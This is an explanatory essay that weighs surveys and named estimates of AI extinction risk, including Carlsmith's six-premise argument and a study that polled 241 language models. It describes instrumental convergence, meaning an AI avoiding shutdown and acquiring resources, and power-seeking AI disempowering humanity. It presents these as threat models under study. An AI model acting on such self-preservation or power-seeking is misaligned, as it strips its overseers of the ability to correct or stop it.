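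The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. With rapid AI progress, their median was 15% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. The AI risk with slow progress was 2%, which implies a total of nearly 7%. In both scenarios, about five percentage points remain for wars, pandemics and all other causes, so the experts seem to expect faster progress to raise the risk from AI without making other catastrophes much more likely.

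That subtraction assumes that AI can be cleanly separated from other causes, which some panellists denied. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Two experts might both expect an engineered pandemic in 2060 that involves an AI model at some point, but one may count it under AI and the other under pandemics.

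The panel also covered a far smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a median of 70%, higher than the experts' 62%, while the public gave 35%. So although superforecasters gave low estimates for extinction, they evidently consider AI dangerous. They doubt that the harm would grow to extinction, and some panellists expect smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

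Many people would survive an event of this size and could check the forecasts. Both groups gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035. Scoring the forecasts will still require care over wording. For example, the panel's experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute didn't count the suspension because the models had already been released.

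## Other expert groups and other questions

People who work on preventing such catastrophes give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists in threats to humanity gave a median estimate of 4.75% for extinction from AI by 2100. Leaders in the same field gave a median of 25% on a broader question in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism.

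### A summit where nobody answered below 5%

The organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 people who let them publish their answers gave a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the typical answer among AI researchers.

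The question doesn't mention AI, so the 25% also covers nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might end human control of the future. It also leaves out AI Impacts' word "severe", and attendees disagreed about what the remaining wording meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence. At least some of the 25% therefore covers futures that some respondents wouldn't call a catastrophe.

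The bigger problem is who attended. The organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk, and later acknowledged that they had drawn heavily from one circle of like-minded people. One critic guessed that this circle represents about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that researchers who expect advanced AI to be far off, or who care mainly about present-day harms, rarely go to a summit on existential security.

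The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows roughly how much selection alone can raise a group's mean estimate. Of the AI researchers who answered the general question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% gave at least 10%. The mean for everyone was 16.2%, and the people below 10% contributed less than three points of that, so the 47% must have averaged between about 29% and 34%. A summit that invited only those researchers would have a mean close to the real summit's 34%, even if they learned nothing new there. The real summit's higher number is therefore weak evidence that deeper study leads to higher estimates. This doesn't show that the attendees are wrong, because people with good reasons to worry would also end up at such an event.

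The attendees also expected advanced AI early. The median attendee gave a 50% chance that AI able to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2033. But attendees who expected it sooner gave only slightly higher risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most invitees had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the project.

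Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, without giving probabilities. The best-known result is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the body of the paper). But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone could do so by thinking that a 1% risk deserves researchers' attention but that most talk of it is exaggerated. We therefore can't infer from the 78% whether researchers have 1%, 5% or 50% in mind.

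Field found that the answers formed two clusters. The first is the view that AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals also tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" and that the risks are overstated, and they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. The second is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop its own drives, and that researchers should be concerned.

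These are clusters of statements, though, not people. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, which shows that they tend to go together. A researcher can still agree with half of each list, and many may do so.

The contrast between professions is starker, but it rests on very few people. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were apparently only seven safety researchers, because every average Field gives for them is a whole number of sevenths. Most of them came from one fellowship.

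### Who has heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence. This is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same sub-goals whatever their final goals are. For example, a system built to prove theorems can't prove any once it's switched off, and could prove more with more computers. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire computers, even though nobody gave it either aim. Many arguments for extinction risk depend on this idea because it explains how a machine could become dangerous without malice.

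According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably more.

Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have agreed with the idea without knowing the term.

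Respondents who knew the safety literature were more concerned, but the link is modest. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Among respondents who knew the concept of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the concept, so the 15% is about four people.

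### Knowledge and concern

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, more than from disagreeing with it. But worried people also have more reason to read about the subject. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms because of their job, and probably took the job because they were concerned. In a sample this small, even seven or eight such people could produce much of the correlation between knowing the terms and being worried. Recalculating it without them would be an easy check.

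In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), around 40% of students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was higher among students who had taken a computer science class in AI, and the difference was statistically significant. The class may have made them more worried, or students who were already worried may have been more likely to take it. The same uncertainty applies to the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the subject.

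Field ran a small experiment that could separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random: a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and respondents reacted similarly to the contrasting texts.

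The test was too weak to show whether ignorance is the main obstacle. If it were, Russell's summary should have done noticeably better than the Wired article, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and each text took under five minutes. A short excerpt is also a poor substitute for knowing a field. One respondent dismissed the reading because its claims "extrapolate naively from a graph".

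People changed their minds more at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed a questionnaire both before and after the event. Few of them were AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and 9% were faculty or academic researchers in any subject.

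| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if hearing the arguments raises concern. But there was no comparison group, and people who had just listened to a speaker predict human extinction may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

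Before the event, attendees who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as those who knew little, and both groups' estimates were high. Many in both groups had probably come to a talk with that title because they were already worried. A link between knowledge and concern could exist among people in general but disappear in this audience, because people who knew little and weren't worried didn't attend.

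The evidence suggests that exposure to the arguments raises some newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening. But differences in exposure can't be the main reason well-informed people disagree, because long study of the arguments barely narrowed the gap between the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

### A median of 50% that nobody wrote down

Kestin and Soares took their question from AI Impacts, and it is worded almost the same as the general question with the 5% median. Their audience's median answer was 50% before the event and 70% afterwards. The difference between 5% and 50% comes mostly from who was in the audience, but the questionnaire probably contributed.

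Attendees had to choose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Each reported median is the midpoint of the range that contained the middle answer. Six of the seven options were at 5% or above. Someone who had no idea and picked the middle option, 40–60%, would count as 50%. Estimates of one in a million and 4% both fell in the bottom range.

The ranges can also make a 5% answer look higher. Someone who thinks the risk is exactly 5% falls in the 5% to 20% range, which has a midpoint of 12.5%. If AI Impacts had used the same ranges and reported midpoints, its median of 5% could have been 12.5%, even if every researcher held the same view.

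Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". This assumption excludes regulation and other outside attempts to prevent the catastrophe. Someone who gives 5% overall because she expects governments to step in could reasonably give a much higher probability under that assumption.

The median's jump from 50% to 70% also exaggerates the effect of the event. The median moved up by one range, but 54 of the 89 people chose the same range as before. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each person's range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%.

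### One greatest worry

Instead of asking for probabilities, a team at University College London asked people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

The team emailed 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the analysis covers 4,260 of them, or 4.3% of those invited. The sample was also broader than AI Impacts', as it included co-authors from other sciences who only apply AI and social scientists who study it. The researchers acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, though it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the 3.4%.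 The answers also predate reasoning models, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out.

No single worry dominated the 3,718 written answers. The team assigned each answer to up to three categories. These are some of the categories.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
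| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Some answers outside the 3.4% would fit AI Impacts' extinction question, which includes disempowerment and, in one version, loss of control. One researcher feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable, and the team put this answer under disempowerment. Adding the disempowerment category and the alignment and control category to existential risk raises the total to at most 8.4%, because some answers may be in more than one category. Some respondents who mentioned malicious use may have had an engineered plague in mind, but few gave details.

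Even 8.4% is a small minority, but it is compatible with a median of 5% because the surveys asked different questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for respondents' biggest worry, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of one particular outcome. If a hundred researchers all gave extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance and considered misinformation certain, they might all name misinformation as their biggest worry. The median would then be 5% even though nobody had named existential risk.

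But someone who multiplied the probability of each harm by its size could well put extinction first even at 5%, since it would kill everyone. The low share suggests that few researchers choose their greatest worry this way. It also makes it unlikely that much of the field considers extinction probable, because people who expected it would surely mention it. This agrees with the AI Impacts data from 2022, when 9% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance. That is close to the 8.4% here, but the samples and questions are so different that the match could be a coincidence.

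Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, draws a stronger conclusion in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion because it allows only one worry, which leaves out everyone who ranks extinction second. Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group mentioned the control of future AI.

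### The case against asking for a number

O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to copy AI Impacts because, they argue, asking for probabilities treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They also think it hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science and leaves respondents no room to describe the problem in their own terms. Citing sociological work on technology, they expected the people closest to AI to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

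The objection about privileged knowledge is the strongest, and Grace and colleagues accept much of it when they say that their respondents are not experts in forecasting. The objection about diversity is only partly right. The AI Impacts answers vary widely, and anyone can see the spread, although a single number doesn't show how unsure each person is. Open questions also leave out information. If a researcher writes "misinformation", nobody can tell whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 0% or 20%.

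The open question didn't lead to a neutral reading of the results either. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The second result doesn't fit neatly with Field's two outlooks, which link wanting speed to seeing AI as a tool.

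Questions about what should happen are easier to answer than questions about extinction, and the answers show some caution. In the University College London survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9% thought it had more risks than benefits. Even so, Tech Brew reports that about 40% opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

Another option is to ask people whether the risk is higher than they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that, in a survey of US national security practitioners, 61% judged the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe to be at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. That 61% could include both someone who put the risk at 2% and would accept no more than 1%, and someone who put it at 30% and would accept no more than 20%.

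## Estimates by individuals and by language models

Survey answers rarely include their reasoning, but Joseph Carlsmith published the full reasoning behind his estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into six steps, gave each one a probability and multiplied them. He got about 5% by 2070, the same figure as the AI researchers' median.

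### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems he calls APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability in his list assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

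| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
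| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40%. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances, but a real system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and its makers can test it and limit what it can do. He also gives the fifth premise 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control.

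His 5% covers less than the survey's because it excludes people using AI as a weapon. The closest AI Impacts question is therefore the one about losing control of AI, which had a median answer of 10% and no time limit. The match with the survey's better-known 5% is probably a coincidence.

Modest changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a product of 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. It would be hard to show that the third premise deserves 40% and not 50%, so a reader who accepts the structure of the argument could reasonably arrive at any figure in that range. Carlsmith got an even wider range, from about 1% to about 40%, when he tested low and high values for the premises. He also says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% partly "depending on my mood".

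In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster AI progress can't explain all of that increase, because even if APS systems were certain to be possible by 2070, his original probabilities for the other premises would give only 7.9%. He must also have raised the probability of at least one later premise, or his allowance for catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

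### Whether long chains bias the product

The usual objection to estimates that multiply the probabilities of several premises is that people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Someone who never goes above 80% for any premise can't get more than about 26% from six premises, or about 11% from ten, however strong the case is.

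It is also difficult to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise assumes a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power and nobody found an easy way to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's world instead might answer 10%, which would lower the final figure to 1.3%.

Carlsmith raises both problems himself. He also raises a third, which is that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false. For example, somebody might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two.

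His reply to the general objection is that short arguments can hide the same steps. People who ask themselves directly whether AI will disempower humanity may forget how many things have to go wrong first. To check his own answer, he compressed the argument into three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.55%. If the number of premises had been lowering his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher figure, but it gave a slightly lower one. This is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

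So the 5% may be too low, but there is no way to say by how much. Carlsmith also gives reasons it may be too high. He has a sense that visions of the future this specific generally turn out wrong, and the people he discusses the subject with most are "heavily selected" for being worried about it.

### Gowers and the layers of argument

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman set up after winning a Fields Medal and giving up mathematical research. Gowers joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

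Gowers sorts arguments into layers rather than multiplying probabilities as Carlsmith does. The bottom layer holds the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the issue. The next layer holds the common replies, and the one above that holds the replies to those. He thinks that until recently his own reasons for not worrying all belonged to the bottom layer. In January 2025 his main reason was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody.

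In Carlsmith's scheme, that objection bears on whether people will build systems that pursue objectives. He gives his second premise a probability of 80%, and the possibility that people won't build such systems accounts for most of the remaining 20%. But a system meets his definition if it makes and carries out plans, whether or not it wants anything in a richer sense. An objector would therefore have to show that AI systems can be useful without such planning.

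Gowers's layers help a reader find out whether her objection already has a standard answer, but not how far that answer should move her estimate. She can work that out, at least roughly, from Carlsmith's table. If she halves his probability for the second premise, her result is half of his.

Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, since the world has more than eight billion people. Usefully, the result is then the same whether the existing risk is 5% or 30%. If 0.1% instead means a thousandth of an existing 5% risk, the result is only about 400,000.

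He also says that putting the chance of AI killing everyone within five years at 30% "in some circles is not an extreme position". Many more people had learned about those circles a month earlier.

### The September 2026 statements

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 115 million views by the next day.

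Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the replies of two senior colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

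Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) explains that mathematicians do not need to rely on AI companies to see how fast AI is developing.

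These reactions support different claims. Marks and Benton's are good evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe, which was Coxon's main point, but they don't tell us much about whether the belief is true. Of all these people, only Hubinger gave a number. The mathematicians' evidence is more independent, but it concerns the speed of progress, so it makes Carlsmith's first premise more likely and has little bearing on the third, about how hard it is to build systems that won't seek power.

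Many people suspected a sales pitch because Anthropic was about to go public. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That doesn't apply to Hubinger, who still worked there, though it would be an odd risk for a company seeking investors to have its head of alignment science say that it lacks a plan.

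Hubinger's estimate is a far stronger claim than the 10% median for losing control of AI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, called the two figures close. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, while the survey question included disempowerment and had no time limit. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2050 was 1.1%, less than a ninth of Hubinger's minimum, even though it allowed 14 more years.

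### How "the next decade" became 2030

Within days, Shendruk (2026) had changed the time limit in Hubinger's estimate. *Stop trusting the extinction math* quotes his sentence correctly, including "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as a "greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". The decade in his estimate runs from September 2026 to September 2036.

The most likely explanation is that journalists confused Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade". Axios had already combined the researchers' warnings in one sentence about AI that could destroy humans "this decade". The 2030 date then appeared in The Irish Times' headline *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* makes the opposite mistake by attributing Hubinger's date to Coxon,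 the researcher who quit, whose limit was the end of the decade.

The misquotation substantially overstates the near-term risk. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. Reaching 10% by then would require a yearly risk of about 2.4%. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, even less of the risk falls in the first few years, and the misquotation exaggerates it by more.

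The outcome being estimated also varies. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, questions Marks's phrase by asking what could be similarly bad to human extinction. AI Impacts at least specifies permanent and severe disempowerment, though that is vague. Marks's phrase leaves each reader to decide which outcomes count.

### Estimates by named people

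Most public figures' estimates come with less information than Hubinger's. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Pinker then suggests 2027 as the date, because *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, gives that as the most likely year. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills people in mid-2030.

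The other figures in this table, apart from Carlsmith's, come from Axios and from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | Cited September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom" | None reported |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | Cited November 2026 | 20–33% | Extinction | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
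| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | August 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | None reported |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Ten years |
| Joseph Carlsmith | May 2022 | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Cited September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | None reported |

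Only two of the seven estimates have a deadline. The predicted outcome can also become more specific as people repeat an estimate, as happened with Amodei's. He referred to things going really, really badly, which could happen without human extinction, but Shendruk lists him at 10–25% for p(doom), defined as the probability that AI causes human extinction.

The table has few low estimates, probably because people who find the numbers meaningless have little reason to publish one. LeCun, for example, considers any such number a wild guess, so he offers a comparison instead of a percentage. A list of famous people's estimates will therefore tend to lean high, whatever the rest of the field thinks, and is a much worse guide to expert opinion than a survey that invites everyone.

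### False authority and the case for numbers

Hubinger's post renewed an old complaint about such figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that "claiming a probability implies expertise". When the public hears 10% from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate, like an engineer's figure for a bridge, even though no field has a record of predicting extinctions. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's. She thinks combining many experts' baseless answers only produces another baseless number.

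In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) focuses on what the estimates are for. He writes that people may make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and that even an accurate forecast can be useless. His example is a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave no serious thought to what form it would take. Even if their forecast had been exactly right, they would still have missed laptops and game consoles.

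Part of the trouble is that people inside and outside AI labs interpret the same number differently. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Headlines can easily omit Hinton's warning that all such figures are wild guesses.

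Carlsmith gives the best defence of stating numbers anyway. He calls his own numbers unstable and subjective, and doubts that his premises are precise enough for proper forecasting. But he thinks a number communicates his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk", and helps people disagree productively. Christiano instead avoided false precision by writing of a "meaningful risk" in the "very near term", so nobody can tell whether he meant 2% by 2030 or 40% by 2028. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research on forecasting Harford describes, found that experts who stay vague are rarely held to account.

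If nobody's hunch about extinction risk is better than anyone else's, then critics who offer confident reassurance have as little support as people who estimate 10%. Someone who tells the public not to worry is also making an estimate, and it is harder to examine than a stated number. Whether such numbers can justify a policy is a separate question.

The defence works well for Carlsmith's 5%, because anyone who disagrees can pick out a premise and give it a different probability, but less well for a bare figure on social media. Hubinger gave an outcome and a time limit, which is more than most people do, and mentioned the lack of a plan for alignment. But a reader wondering why he said 10% rather than 2% could only trust him or dismiss him, which is what Gold and Shendruk object to.

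Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which tries to make the forecasts easier to check. In it, AI systems forecast AI disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller disasters should happen often enough to show how accurate the forecasts are. Harford reports that the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Killing everyone would include killing a billion, so these forecasts contradict Hubinger's.

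### What 241 language models answered

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment, using the exact wording. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how long it reasons before answering.

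At their default settings, the models gave a median of 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Researchers' answers to the same question in 2023 were five times as spread out. When the models had to choose a main cause, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

The models' answers should not be counted as those of 241 more experts. Different companies train their language models on much of the same human writing, which may well include the survey question and its published results. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. That share is only a rough guide to the influence of published figures, because a model can learn a number in training without mentioning its source, and a model that mentions a survey may not have based its answer on it. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent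 judgements.

When opinions share a source, adding more of them helps very little. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* models is only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, which is just an illustration, the result is about two. The narrow spread therefore doesn't show that the models are close to the truth. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

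The survey's answers to this question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so the models didn't simply repeat them. But 10% was the survey's median for losing control of AI, the cause that the models overwhelmingly chose. It is also the lower end of Hinton's and Amodei's ranges, and journalists often repeat it. Kauk suggests that the models give something like an average of what people have written, adjusted by the training that shapes how they respond. The study can't show which published numbers influenced them most. Kauk has released the raw replies, so someone could check whether the models that mention surveys answer closer to 5% than the rest.

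More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. This doesn't obviously fit the idea of an echo. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models are beginning to understand what they can do, and that their estimates partly reflect this.

The release dates are evidence against that interpretation. Newer models are usually more capable than older ones at the same price, so they should also have given higher estimates, but Kauk found no clear sign that they did. Their estimates were closer together, as one would expect if they had all been trained on more of the same articles about p(doom). Extra reasoning also barely changed the estimates, mostly raising the upper end of the models' ranges.

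A developer could test whether a language model's 10% estimate repeats published estimates by training a model on text with all of them removed and asking it the same question. Until somebody does, the 10% is better evidence of what estimates have been published than of how dangerous AI is. It may also influence later estimates, since anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk will probably get an answer near 10%, and a researcher who asks before filling in the next survey could give that number as her own.

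## What repeated surveys can show about changing opinion

Only a comparison of surveys from before and after can show whether chatbots or the warnings of September 2026 have changed researchers' estimates. AI Impacts designed its survey series for such comparisons and has asked nearly the same questions in every round since 2016, apart from adding new ones and making small edits to tasks that had become inaccurate. The answers changed a good deal between 2022 and 2023, although the median stayed at 5%.

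### Four rounds and three sets of results

Grace and colleagues report these results from the first three rounds. For extremely bad outcomes in 2016, they give only the median.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcomes, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcomes, mean | – | 14% | 9% |
| Extremely bad outcomes, share at 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcomes, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
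| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Survey answers became clearly less optimistic between 2016 and 2022, although the median probability for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%. The median for extremely good outcomes halved, and the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose by 19 points. That rise is too large to put down to chance, even with samples of only 167 and 263 people.

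The next survey came only about fourteen months later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people signed two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance came forward by 13 years, after moving by just one year in the previous six. Yet the probabilities they gave for extremely bad outcomes fell.

This is a little surprising, since experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect faster progress to bring more risk. But the long-run question already assumes that HLMI will exist, so an earlier date doesn't have to change the answer. Grace and colleagues describe the change as a slight shift away from extreme outcomes, good and bad, though "slight" understates the change for bad outcomes, where the mean fell by more than a third.

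The 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues came between the first two rounds, and 524 of the 2,652 researchers they invited took part. Its median for extremely good outcomes was 20%, the same as in 2016, but its median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%. Adding it to the series would give 5, 2, 5 and 5%, but one survey by a different team with somewhat different wording is weak evidence that worry fell sharply and then recovered. Heaping could also have turned a small difference between the groups into a drop from 5% to 2%.

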